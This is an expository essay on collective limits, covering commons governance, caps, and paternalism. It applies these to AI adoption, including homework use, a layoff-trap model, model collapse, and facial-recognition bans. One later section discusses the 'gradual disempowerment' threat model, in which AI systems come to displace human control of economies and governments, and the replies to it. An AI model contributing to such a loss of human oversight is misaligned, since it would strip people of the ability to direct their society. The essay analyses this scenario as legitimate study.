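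Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judged that Lindblom's critique of comprehensive planning had stood up well. The weakness of Lindblom's alternative is that it neglects important values, among other things, as the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a summary of his article, points out. *Assessing incrementalism* reports his answer that every important value has a watchdog, some group that will protest when a policy damages it. But filling one acre of marsh seldom hurts anyone enough to make them protest.

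Lindblom's small steps also differ from the small decisions that emptied Ithaca's trains. His official changes a policy slightly, looks at the effect on the whole country and adjusts, whereas a traveller who drives to Syracuse learns nothing about the railway's accounts. The method therefore suits a council that decides the total. Such a council could lower its marsh limit by 20 acres and study the results before going further. Lindblom later pointed out that a fast series of small steps can add up to drastic change, as Travelwest's *Incrementalism or muddling through* (2020) notes. A reformer who watches the total can use this to make large changes, but small steps can also do great damage if nobody is watching.

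Hayek disliked muddling through. In *Individualism* (Hayek, 1946), a lecture he gave in December 1945, he complained that thirty years of pragmatism without principles had led to "a state of affairs which nobody wanted". He preferred general rules that people could predict and plan around. A cap with a fixed review date gives people some of that predictability and still lets legislators learn, as Lindblom recommended.

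### What prices leave out

Prices carry no information about externalities. If a tin smelter poisons a river and pays nothing for the damage, tin stays cheap and canners everywhere use too much of it.

Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) gives deforestation, some farming methods and factory smoke as cases in which the owner of a property cannot be charged for the harm its use causes, and concludes that direct regulation has to replace prices there. Hayek also approved of bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours, provided that they applied to all producers equally and their benefits exceeded their costs. But he opposed controlling the price or quantity of particular commodities, because prices would then stop reflecting every relevant change.

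A fishing quota falls on both sides of that line. It controls the quantity of a commodity, but it exists because each boat leaves fewer fish for the others and pays nothing for doing so. Tradable shares ease the conflict. If fuel becomes expensive, the price of a share changes and boats adjust, much as Hayek's tin users did. But regulators can't tell from that price whether the total is right, because it reflects what a ton of fish is worth to the boats, and others may bear part of the harm.

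The book also anticipates Kahn. Hayek imagined that British cars might become better and cheaper if everyone had to use the same model. He wrote that people might all prefer that outcome "but that no individual ever gets the choice". He still opposed compulsion, because nobody can predict which of many varieties will lead to something better. This is a good argument against making everyone drive the same model, but it is weaker against a limit on total exhaust fumes, which leaves engineers free to try any design that stays within it.

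### How much a cap has to know

As in the example of the two companies with 120 allowances, a government that caps pollution and allows trade can let firms, which know their own costs, divide the total among themselves. It still has to judge how much harm the pollution does and roughly what the cuts will cost overall. This division of labour is close to the one Hayek himself proposed, in which the state sets general rules and individuals decide whatever depends on the circumstances of time and place.

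Planners need more knowledge to draw a growth boundary, because they must choose which farms to include, and they can misjudge, as Metro did at Damascus. They need still more to write a detailed plan for streets, shops and densities, because they can make a separate mistake on every block.

Some of the necessary knowledge is also not local. A farmer can see how much water his well yields, but not how much remains in the aquifer, the layer of rock that holds the water beneath the whole district. Measuring that takes readings from many wells and some geology, the kind of scientific knowledge that Hayek thought experts might hold best.

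### A limit set by the people who use the pasture

Where local knowledge matters, the people who have it can decide the total themselves. In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel adopted a rule that no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The rule limited the herd by how much hay each family could store, which neighbours could check, so nobody had to calculate how many cows the mountain could support. A local official fined families that exceeded their quota and kept half of each fine. Outsiders who bought land in the village gained no right to graze. The anthropologist Robert Netting found villagers still enforcing the rule more than four centuries later.

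The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used Törbel as a leading case in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. She compared it with other shared resources that had lasted for centuries, and with some that had failed, and arrived at eight design principles:

- The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group entitled to use it.
- The rules on use suit local conditions.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help change them.
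- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
- Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
- Higher authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules.
- In larger systems, small groups run their own affairs within wider layers of organisation.

Törbel's rule was an aggregate decision because it was explicit, collective and binding on every cattle owner. The case therefore undermines the assumption that only a distant planner can set a total. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) added that large studies of Nepalese irrigation and of forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always do better than users. In laboratory experiments, just letting people talk to each other reduced overuse.

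Villages that managed their pastures well for centuries are easier to find in the records than villages that ruined theirs, so these cases don't show how often users succeed. Users are also poor judges of harm that falls elsewhere. Farmers along a canal may agree on a total that works for them but leaves the next valley dry. As with housing, the decision then has to be made at a higher level, by people who know less about local conditions.

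### How wrong a limit can be and still help

Planners make mistakes, but letting the total emerge from individual decisions is better only if those mistakes are larger than the error that would occur without a limit.

Suppose farmers pump water from a shared aquifer. The first acre-foot (enough water to cover an acre one foot deep) is worth $200 to them and each further one is worth $1 less, so without a limit they pump 200. Each acre-foot pumped also does $80 of harm to a town whose springs the aquifer feeds. The best total is 120 acre-feet, where the value of pumping one more would equal the harm. Pumping the extra 80 causes a net loss of about $3,200.

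If the farmers can trade their shares, any cap between 40 and 200 is better than none. A planner who badly misjudges the case and sets the cap at 90 causes a loss of only $450. But if the harm is $10 an acre-foot, the best total is 190, and a cap of 90 causes a loss of $5,000, compared with $50 without a cap. A crude limit is therefore worth having when the uncharged harm is clearly large, but a planner who knows little should probably leave the total alone when the harm may be small.

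Planners can also correct a limit as evidence arrives, provided the law lets them and the harm shows up soon enough to measure. The Edwards Aquifer in Texas meets both conditions. It supplies San Antonio and feeds springs where several endangered species live. In 1956, during a long drought, Comal Springs stopped flowing for months. After a lawsuit over those species, a 1993 state law capped pumping at 450,000 acre-feet a year, with a lower cap to follow. Existing users had claims to more water than that, and in 2007 the legislature raised the cap to 572,000.

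Legislators chose the new figure largely to fit the claims, so it is a poor estimate of what the springs can bear. However, the aquifer authority monitors water levels in certain wells and the flow of the springs. When these fall past fixed points, permit holders must cut their pumping, and the cuts deepen as the drought gets worse. Officials can do this without knowing what water is worth on any farm, and users can buy or lease many of the rights from each other. The knowledge problem is manageable here because officials can see the springs falling while there is still time to act.

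A Saxon legislature that wanted to limit spruce in 1800 would have had no such warning. Nobody knew how to measure the trees' effect on the soil, and the timber figures made spruce look like a success. The crop took 80 years to grow, and the decline appeared only in the second crop. A legislature that reviewed its limit every ten years would have heard seven encouraging reports before the first harvest. Any limit it chose would have been a guess, and revising it to fit the evidence would have meant allowing more spruce.

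The objection is strongest in cases like this one, where nobody can measure the harm, and against detailed plans, which need local facts at every point. Even then, it gives no reason to trust the total that emerges from separate decisions. Landowners who followed the price of timber had the same reason to plant spruce as the state's foresters, and the price contained no more information about the soil than the tables did. Scott compared a mixed forest to a merchant's fleet of many different ships, some of which will survive any weather. A legislature could have required every large forest to keep some of its old mixed woodland without first estimating the damage from spruce. That requirement would have reduced timber revenue for most of a century before anyone could show that the sacrifice was worthwhile.

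## Whether a collective limit is paternalistic

Even if a legislature knew the right total, it might not be entitled to enforce it, because adults can usually decide for themselves how long to work or which apps to use. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), defined paternalism roughly as interference with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own good. He later wrote, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, that one person acts paternalistically towards another if she interferes with his liberty or autonomy without his consent and only because she believes it will benefit him.

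An aggregate decision always interferes with liberty, and it usually binds some people who voted against it or had no vote. But it often fails the last condition for paternalism, that people be restricted for their own good. In the town with the shopping street, a rule that keeps a household shopping there costs it a $200 saving and spares it only 30 cents of damage. The town restricts that household for the sake of the other 999, who are restricted partly for its sake.

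Limits that protect outsiders hardly raise the question of paternalism. A power company made to cut its sulphur emissions may complain that the cap is unfair, but not that the government is protecting it from itself. Dworkin did not extend this reasoning to a ban on making cigarettes, because smokers can avoid the harm by not smoking. Paternalism is a serious charge when the people who make a choice also suffer from it, as with long working hours, dangerous sports or apps on which users waste their evenings.

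### Mill's nine-hour day

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good never justifies coercing him. But in Book V, chapter XI of his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he described workers who might need a law to get the hours they wanted.

Suppose factory workers earn $10 for a ten-hour day, and would still earn $10 if they all worked nine hours. A man who stops after nine hours while the others work ten will lose his job or a tenth of his pay. If everyone agrees to stop at nine, hourly pay rises to $1.11, and anyone who breaks the agreement and works ten hours earns $11.11. The more people keep to nine hours, the more each can gain by working ten. But once enough people work ten hours, everyone has to do so again, for the old $10.

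Mill thought a law limiting working hours would "give effect to" the workers' judgment of their own interests, because it would stop individuals from undermining a shorter day by working longer. He did not recommend such a law. His argument assumed that wages would hold up, which he treated as a question of fact. He would have preferred a custom of short hours that anyone was free to ignore, but doubted that it would last.

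In the same chapter, Mill attacked the Factory Acts for restricting women's hours along with children's, arguing that women were as capable as men of managing their own affairs. The same limit on hours could therefore be paternalistic or not, depending on whether it carried out the workers' own judgment or replaced it.

### Hockey helmets and relative position

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), opens with a Newsweek report on professional hockey players who didn't wear helmets. Some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, that he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all do it. Another, shaken by a teammate's head injury, promised to start wearing one whatever anyone said, but Schelling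 observed that he still played without it.

It is less certain that players would have voted for a helmet rule. Schelling reported no vote, and a 2005 column in the Taipei Times claims that players almost always favour helmet rules in secret ballots but gives no figures. Most National Hockey League players already wore helmets when the league made them compulsory in 1979, so individual choice had achieved more than the usual account suggests.

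The economist Robert Frank has long argued that competition for relative position causes the same problem outside sport. The Taipei Times column applies this argument to schools. When every family spends more to live near a good school, house prices rise and half of all children still attend schools in the bottom half. Suppose a worker takes a dangerous job at $1,000 instead of a safe one at $900. Economists usually infer that safety is worth less than $100 to her. But if she and other parents all take dangerous jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools, they all give up safety and none gets a better school. She might therefore vote for a safety rule even though she would not choose the safe job on her own.

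The column defends American overtime law in the same way. Employers must pay extra for hours beyond 40 a week, so they offer fewer of the long hours that employees might accept merely to keep up with rivals for promotion. But people also want money for things unrelated to rank. A worker who needs the extra $100 for medicine is worse off under a safety rule even if everyone else obeys it. Frank's argument supports a limit only to the extent that people are competing for position, and we cannot tell from their behaviour alone how much they are doing so.

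This argument also does not support helmet laws for motorcyclists, who gain no advantage over other riders by going without a helmet. *A broader liberty* (2009) lists these laws among the health rules that mainly protect the people they restrict.

### Whose preference the limit carries out

The argument that a collective limit is not paternalistic runs as follows:

1. The members of a group each prefer a limit on everyone to no limit.
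2. A binding limit carries out that preference.
3. Enforcing a person's own preference does not override it.
4. The limit is therefore not paternalistic.

The first premise is the weak one, because groups are rarely unanimous. Even in the experiment where most TikTok users chose a shutdown, 40% did not. Several philosophers in the 1980s, including Dworkin, replied that if lawmakers pass a rule for the sake of a majority who want it, the rule is not paternalistic, though it may be unfair to the minority.

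Kalle Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, gives an example that helps show when this reply works. Three people each want to hit one of the others. A is after B, B is after C, and C is after A. Someone separates them. All three may object, but each is safer because the person after him cannot reach him, and nobody benefits from being held back himself. Grill concludes that this is not paternalism. Separating two rival fans who both wanted to fight would be paternalism, because the risk was part of what each wanted.

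By this test, the nine-hour law is not paternalistic even towards a worker who voted against it. The purpose of stopping him from working a tenth hour is to protect the others, and he gains only because the law also stops them. A law that kept him off a dangerous machine for his own safety would be paternalistic towards him, even if most of his colleagues had asked for it. Grill accepts that one law can be paternalistic towards some people and not towards others.

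A limit that is not paternalistic can still be unjustified. Grill (2009) objected in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* that the philosophers of the 1980s had paid too little attention to the minority's loss of liberty, which is the same whatever the lawmakers' motives. He imagined a group of warriors who often spend warm afternoons lounging in a courtyard. Of these, 81% mildly approve of a ban and would go for walks instead. The other 19% can bear the training only because they rest there together. A rule that treats 80% support as the group's consent would allow the ban, even though the ban would benefit the majority very little and harm the minority greatly.

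A majority can also consist mostly of people who want to limit someone else. Suppose 100 people vote 70 to 30 to ban slot machines, but 50 of the 70 never gamble and vote for the ban to save gamblers from themselves. The other 20 are gamblers who want the ban for their own sake, while 30 gamblers oppose it. Most of the people whose behaviour the ban changes are therefore against it, even though the vote looks like a group restraining itself. Counting gamblers' votes separately would reveal this.

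Some of the people bound by a collective limit have no vote on it. The 1979 helmet rule exempted players who had already signed professional contracts. In 2013, when the league and the players' union made visors compulsory, they exempted players with more than 25 games' experience. The union said most of the players it polled supported the change, but the rule applied to newcomers. Such a rule may still be wise, but Mill's argument does not cover it, because the people it binds never agreed to it.

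Children cannot vote, but Dworkin accepted paternalism towards them within limits. He described a parent's restriction as a wager that the child will later see the sense of it. This reasoning is riskier with adults, because people can approve of a rule merely because they have got used to it.

A rule can also change what a choice means to other people. Schelling pointed out that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. How players feel about wearing helmets before there is a rule may therefore be a poor guide to how they would feel under one.

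Stockholm let its residents try a congestion charge before voting on it. About a third of them supported the charge before the city ran a seven-month trial in 2006. After the trial ended, a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring the charge back. They had recently driven both with and without it, so their approval was better informed than a vote beforehand would have been. But suburban drivers would also have to pay, and most of the suburbs that held their own votes rejected the charge.

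### How much choice each design leaves

Dworkin proposed that a government that can achieve its aim without restricting liberty must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience. He meant this for paternalistic laws, but it is also a reasonable way to treat an outvoted minority. The designs below are ordered roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Design | What someone who objects can do | Example |
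|---|---|---|
| Pledge with a threshold | Decline to sign | Parents who agree to delay smartphones |
| Cap with trade | Buy a larger share | Alaskan halibut quotas |
| Limit with exemptions | Qualify for an exemption or request one | Britain's 48-hour week |
| Ban | Campaign for repeal | Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s |

Which limits are most restrictive depends partly on money. A poor fisherman who cannot afford quota may find a tradable cap as restrictive as a ban, and would be better off with an exemption for small boats.

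A threshold pledge takes effect only once enough people have signed. In a hypothetical class of 25 children, each child's parents would pay $300 a year to keep their child off a smartphone. A child without one misses messages and invitations, a loss the parents put at $20 for every classmate who has a phone. If all the others have phones, the loss is $480, so every family buys one. If 11 families wait, each of their children has only 14 classmates with phones. The loss falls to $280, so waiting is worthwhile, and the remaining families would do better to wait too.

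Schelling called this number k, the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraint even if nobody else joins. If a pledge takes effect only once k people have signed, no signer risks being almost alone. Wait Until 8th, which began in Texas in 2017, asks American parents to hold off on smartphones until the end of eighth grade, when children are about 14. The pledge takes effect when ten families in a school grade have signed. Ten families would be almost enough in the invented class, but if what matters is the share of classmates with phones, a grade of 100 would need 39. Ten could still be enough if their children were mainly friends with each other. In the Irish town of Greystones, parents' associations at eight primary schools avoided this problem in 2023 by adopting a joint voluntary code.

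Evidence on uptake is limited. A British pact run by the campaign group Smartphone Free Childhood opened in September 2024 and had more than 100,000 signatures by early 2025, in a country with about ten million schoolchildren. Signatures do not show how many children went without phones, and many of the parents who signed might have waited anyway.

Pledges also suit only some problems. Schelling distinguished improvements that last on their own once people reach them from those that always need enforcement. The invented class is an example of the first kind and Mill's nine-hour day of the second, because the reward for breaking the nine-hour agreement grows as more people keep it. The students still wanted $39 to stay off TikTok when others had an offer to leave, which suggests that some apps may need enforcement too.

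A cap-and-trade system binds everyone, but it can also give people new choices. Before 1995, regulators kept Alaska's halibut catch within the total limit by opening the fishery for only a day or two at a time, so crews went out whatever the weather. Under individual quotas, the season lasts about eight months, and quota owners can choose which days to fish.

Britain has limited the average working week to 48 hours since 1998, but most workers can opt out in writing, and an employer may not punish anyone who refuses to do so. The opt-out respects people who want longer hours, though it brings back Mill's problem if ambitious workers sign and the others feel they have to keep up. An exemption that depends on a particular need, such as a medical one, is less likely to spread, but someone has to judge each request.

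Since December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, and parents cannot exempt their children. The regulator says the platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within weeks, although children may have opened others. A ban spares parents from organising each class, but it also overrules those who think their own child is ready. Under Dworkin's principle, a government would first have to show that something milder, such as a pledge, could not achieve the same aim. The small share of British parents who have signed is some evidence that pledges are not enough, but it could also mean that many parents do not want to wait.

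## Whether AI adoption is a case of the problem

Gradual AI adoption is a case of the tyranny of small decisions if two conditions hold. Each person or firm must have a good reason to adopt AI given what others are doing, and the same people must prefer a different overall level of adoption from the one their choices produce. Parents who reluctantly allow smartphones because every classmate has one now face a similar choice about AI. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, since people rarely pay for a tool they have no use for. The second is harder to test, because few researchers have asked people about the overall level of adoption.

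### Parents and AI for homework

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their child's education. Each parent gave four answers, one for each scenario in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers selected one parent in 100 for a real payout, based on the scenario closest to the AI use they found in their survey. As in Bursztyn's TikTok experiment, a random draw gave parents a reason to answer truthfully.

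ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) reports that parents' offers rose by an average of $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI. Offers were about $11, or more than 60%, higher when 80% of other teenagers used it than when 20% did. These figures imply that parents would pay almost $18 even if only 20% used it, so much of the demand does not depend on how many other teenagers use AI.

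All the parents read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they are using it. About half, chosen at random, also read that students with access to AI had scored nearly 20% lower on a later quantitative reasoning test taken without it. Parents who read this warning expected, on average, that AI would harm such skills, while the others expected it to help. The warning had almost no effect on what parents would pay, but 57% of those who read it said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools, compared with 44% of the others.

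The warning therefore changed how parents would vote but not what they would buy. Among parents who favoured a ban but let their own child use AI, the most common reason was the fear of falling behind, which about 20% mentioned. In a follow-up with 200 parents, most said they would not let their child use AI if other teenagers did not. Another follow-up found little evidence that parents took widespread use as a sign that AI was good. Those who read that 80% of teenagers used AI did not rate it significantly higher than those who read that 40% did, and were no less likely to want a ban.

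A second experiment with 999 parents, some of them in Britain and Canada, left out the message about AI's benefits. Other teenagers' use of AI again raised parents' demand for it, and the warning reduced that demand somewhat more than in the first experiment. The combined results appeared in a scientific journal in 2026 as *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*.

The evidence that parents would reject the total is weaker than the evidence that they respond to each other. The researchers recruited parents online and kept only the 49.9% who correctly answered a question about how the payment worked. The question about a ban offered only two options, present use or no AI at all, and no money depended on the answer. Without the warning, most parents did not choose the ban.

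The warning also came from one trial with Turkish high school students. In that trial, a tutoring version that guided students through problems without giving them the answers did little or no harm to later learning. Parents who knew this might prefer a rule about the kind of AI students use. In Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026), 57.6% of American parents of middle and high school students wanted materials on responsible AI use in all classes. A parent could want those materials and still oppose unrestricted chatbots.

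Many schools have let their total use of AI grow without deciding what it should be. Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed American school principals and found that AI use had spread rapidly, while policies, teacher training and guidance for students had lagged behind.

### The AI layoff trap

Firms may face a similar problem when they replace workers who are also their customers with AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs, but its competitors bear most of the resulting loss in spending. The table gives the model's terms and illustrative values.

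| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage for one task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| η | Share of a displaced worker's lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 0.3 |
| k | Friction, or how fast the cost of fitting AI into a firm's work rises as it automates more | 1 |

Automating a task saves s = w − c, or 0.7. The displaced worker loses 0.7 of income after replacement and would have spent half of that on the industry's products. The industry's sales therefore fall by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, or 0.35. If N identical firms share the sales equally, the firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N of the loss. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs kα. A firm stops when that cost equals its remaining gain, which gives:

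Each firm deciding alone: α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

All firms deciding together: α = (s − ℓ)/k

With very many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero, so each firm automates 70% of its tasks, although their combined profits would be highest at 35%. Compared with no automation, profits per task rise by about 0.06 at 35% but don't rise at all at 70%, because lost sales and friction cancel the whole saving. Workers' total income falls by 24.5% at 35% automation and by 49% at 70%.

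Firms in this model would reject the total they produce, as the second condition requires. But the total that replaced it would depend on who voted. Workers lose income with every automated task, so they would vote for no automation. A planner who gave workers' income half as much weight as profits would also choose none.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compared six policies. A basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount, and a proportional tax on profits takes the same share whatever a firm does, so neither changes how much firms automate. Retraining, profit-sharing and an agreement among some firms all narrow the gap, but each member of the agreement would gain by breaking it. Only a tax on each automated task closes the gap completely. With very many firms, the right tax is 0.35, which halves the saving from automation.

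They did not analyse a cap, but their equations imply that a binding cap of 35% would also close the gap. Every firm gains by automating up to 70% whatever the others do, so under the cap each would automate 35%. If firms could trade allowances to automate, the price would be 0.35 per task, the same as the tax.

The tax and the cap would have different effects if AI became cheaper than officials expected. If its cost fell to 0.1, the joint optimum would rise to 55%. Firms paying the tax would choose that level, while the cap would hold them at 35%. Weitzman's rule applies here too, because in this model each displaced worker costs the industry the same amount however many others have lost their jobs. Under either policy, officials would have to observe how much each firm automates or use a proxy, such as the number of AI tokens it uses.

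### What would break the model

The basic model has one industry, one period, identical firms and fixed wages, and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The gap generally remained when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allowed wages to fall, new firms to enter the industry, or owners to spend some of their profits there. It disappears if one firm has the whole market, because that firm bears all the lost sales.

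The result depends most on what happens to displaced workers. If they recover all their income, η is 1, and firms deciding alone choose the joint optimum of 70%. A cap of 35% would then block half the worthwhile automation. If workers move into better-paid jobs, firms automate too little and should receive a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

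The model also measures losses in money. In its basic version, firms produce as much as before and the price falls until everything sells, so part of the apparent loss reflects cheaper goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain when AI raises output.

The comparison also omits the central bank. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, started from the same externality and found that lower interest rates could turn an AI slump into a boom. The bank would face higher inflation at first, and might later be unable to cut rates far enough, so they also recommended employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. In the layoff model, a subsidy of 0.35 for each task a person still does would have the same effect on firms' choices as the automation tax. The claim that only a tax works therefore applies only to the six policies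 compared.

### Gains, adoption and jobs so far

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the financial technology firm Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The economist Claudia Sahm disagreed, writing in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026) that Block is not representative of the tens of millions of American businesses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs have not yet reached the scale and speed at which their model's effects would show up in profits.

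American firms have adopted AI fairly slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. This measure can miss growth within firms, because a company counts once whether it automates one task or half its tasks.

AI's effect on employment is small overall but may be larger for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If each firm hires fewer beginners and expects to recruit experienced staff trained elsewhere, all firms could later run short of experienced staff. That would be a small-decisions problem even without mass unemployment, but the employment gap does not show that it is happening.

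David George, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" (Fortune, 2026). His firm has a financial interest in AI's success, though that doesn't make him wrong. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper, forecasts differ because they depend on how fast AI improves and spreads, how well it can replace people, and how well firms and workers adapt.

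In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve about 15% more problems per hour. A customer who gets an answer sooner benefits no matter how many other companies use AI, but a job applicant with a polished AI-written letter loses her advantage once every applicant has one. Studies that compare users with non-users can miss this difference, as measures of individual consumer surplus do. People have little reason to reject widespread adoption when its benefits, like the customer's, do not shrink as more people use AI.

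### When AI use makes AI worse

Widespread use could also damage the technology itself through model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety that can occur when developers train AI on the output of earlier AI. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, modelled people who work in pairs and share the results. Each person can do their own part, have AI do it, or do nothing.

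In one of their examples, a person's own work takes 2 units of effort and is worth 2.25 to her and 2.25 to her partner. Using AI takes only 1.5 units of effort, and its work is just as good at first, so people start to use it. Its quality falls as more people use it, and when half the population does, its work is worth only 1.75 to each partner. A user then loses 0.5 in quality and saves 0.5 in effort, so nobody gains by switching. The average person ends up with a net benefit of 2.25, compared with 2.5 if AI had never existed.

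Baumann and colleagues proved that AI always reduces welfare in cases like this one, where people would do the work without AI and some still do it themselves once AI is available. In supplementary calculations, they found that the best outcome still includes some AI use, a quarter as much as people choose freely. In the example, that is 12.5% of the population, and the average person gets about 2.53. A ban would therefore be better than free choice, and a cap at the right level would be slightly better than a ban. For tasks that nobody would do without AI, such as transcribing routine meetings, they found that AI raises welfare even when its quality declines.

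Baumann and colleagues did not measure how strongly AI use reduces model quality in practice, and whether adoption is a case of the problem depends on this. Developers have kept improving their models while AI-written text has spread, so any collapse has so far been outweighed by other improvements. They recommend detecting and labelling AI-generated material so that developers can control what goes into training. If that works, there is less reason to limit how many people use AI.

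A related problem would remain even with better training data. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) also makes a theoretical argument that decisions to delegate work to AI can make sense individually but together lower shared standards of knowledge. For example, an analyst who doesn't check an AI-written report saves an hour, but much of the harm from its mistakes falls on her readers. Hila proposes that institutions set standards that commit everyone to checking.

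### Whether people could still reverse the total

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a much larger loss. They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these institutions need people's work. A government that relies on income taxes, for example, has a reason to keep its workers productive and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work and taxes on AI profits fund the state, that reason weakens.

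This change can happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that does not, so each has a reason to hand over more decisions to AI. The companies that gain can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that people could permanently lose the ability to direct society, and perhaps to meet their basic needs. They wrote that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this.

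If they are right, AI adoption would be an unusually severe case of the problem. Ithaca's travellers lost their train service but could still vote and raise money to replace it. People who had lost their economic and political influence could not easily enforce a cap on AI, so people would have to set one before the harm was obvious.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but finds the argument for economic disempowerment unconvincing as stated. People might live on shares in AI companies or on taxes the state collects from those companies. Kulveit and colleagues allowed for this but argued that people could stay rich while their share of economic decisions shrank. A state that no longer needed its citizens' work might also have less reason to keep paying them. How serious this is depends on whether elections and courts can protect people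 who have little economic power.

The scenario also depends on AI continuing to advance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. A recession, a technical obstacle or a political backlash could interrupt that progress, and voters who noticed the trend early enough might slow it.

Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's (2025) forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment*, questioned whether a peaceful loss of human power would be bad from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that the Industrial Revolution reduced aristocrats' influence and that few people regret this. Aristocrats might well have voted against industrialisation, so an aggregate outcome is not necessarily worse overall just because people would vote against it. But when aristocrats lost power, many other people gained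 it. If all of humanity lost power to AI, the comparison would hold only if AI systems had interests that counted morally.

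## Bans on particular technologies and AI applications

A ban on one use of AI is an aggregate decision that sets the total of that use at zero. Legislators may agree on such a ban even if they cannot say how much AI a society should use overall. It is narrower than a pause on building data centres, which restricts the computing power behind every use.

A ban can cause a larger loss than no limit at all, though. In the shared aquifer example, where each acre-foot did $80 of harm, unlimited pumping caused a loss of $3,200. A ban on pumping would cause a loss of $7,200, because farmers would give up all the water that was worth more than the harm. If the harm were $150 an acre-foot, a ban would still be too strict, but it would lose only $1,250, against $11,250 for unlimited pumping. With these figures, a ban is better than no limit once the harm exceeds $100 an acre-foot, which is half the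 value of the first acre-foot.

### What a ban has to define

The drafters of a ban must decide which application it covers, whom it binds, what exceptions it allows and who enforces it. San Francisco had trouble with the first of these decisions almost immediately. In May 2019 its Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to stop the police and other city departments from using facial recognition, which identifies people by comparing images of their faces with a database of photographs. Officials then realised that the ordinance also covered city-issued iPhones, which unlock by recognising their owner's face, and the board had to amend it.

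The ordinance applied to city departments but not to shops or federal officers. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. Baltimore banned most private use in 2021 but could not bind its police department, which was then a state agency.

### Facial recognition in American cities

A detective with a photograph of a robber has a good reason to run a facial recognition search. The number of searches across a city, and the cameras that feed them, determine whether residents can still go about unidentified, but no detective decides that. False matches have also led to wrongful arrests. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) recounts the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police held for 30 hours because of a false match.

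More than a dozen cities followed San Francisco, including Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis. Some officers got around the bans by asking other agencies to run searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had done this at least five times, without finding a match, and that Austin police had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring department. San Francisco's ordinance also forbade using information obtained from facial recognition, so the problem was enforcement. A police spokesman said the requests had broken the rules, but the department faced no consequences from the city.

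New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, during a surge in murders, it reversed the ban and let police use the technology to investigate violent crimes. Politico examined 15 searches from the following year and found that nine produced no match and three of the six matches were wrong. Meanwhile, a private non-profit was sending officers live alerts when its own cameras recognised a wanted person, which the new rules did not allow. The police chief halted the alerts in 2025.

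In July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. A year later, the legislature authorised it for a list of purposes, provided the software met an accuracy standard.

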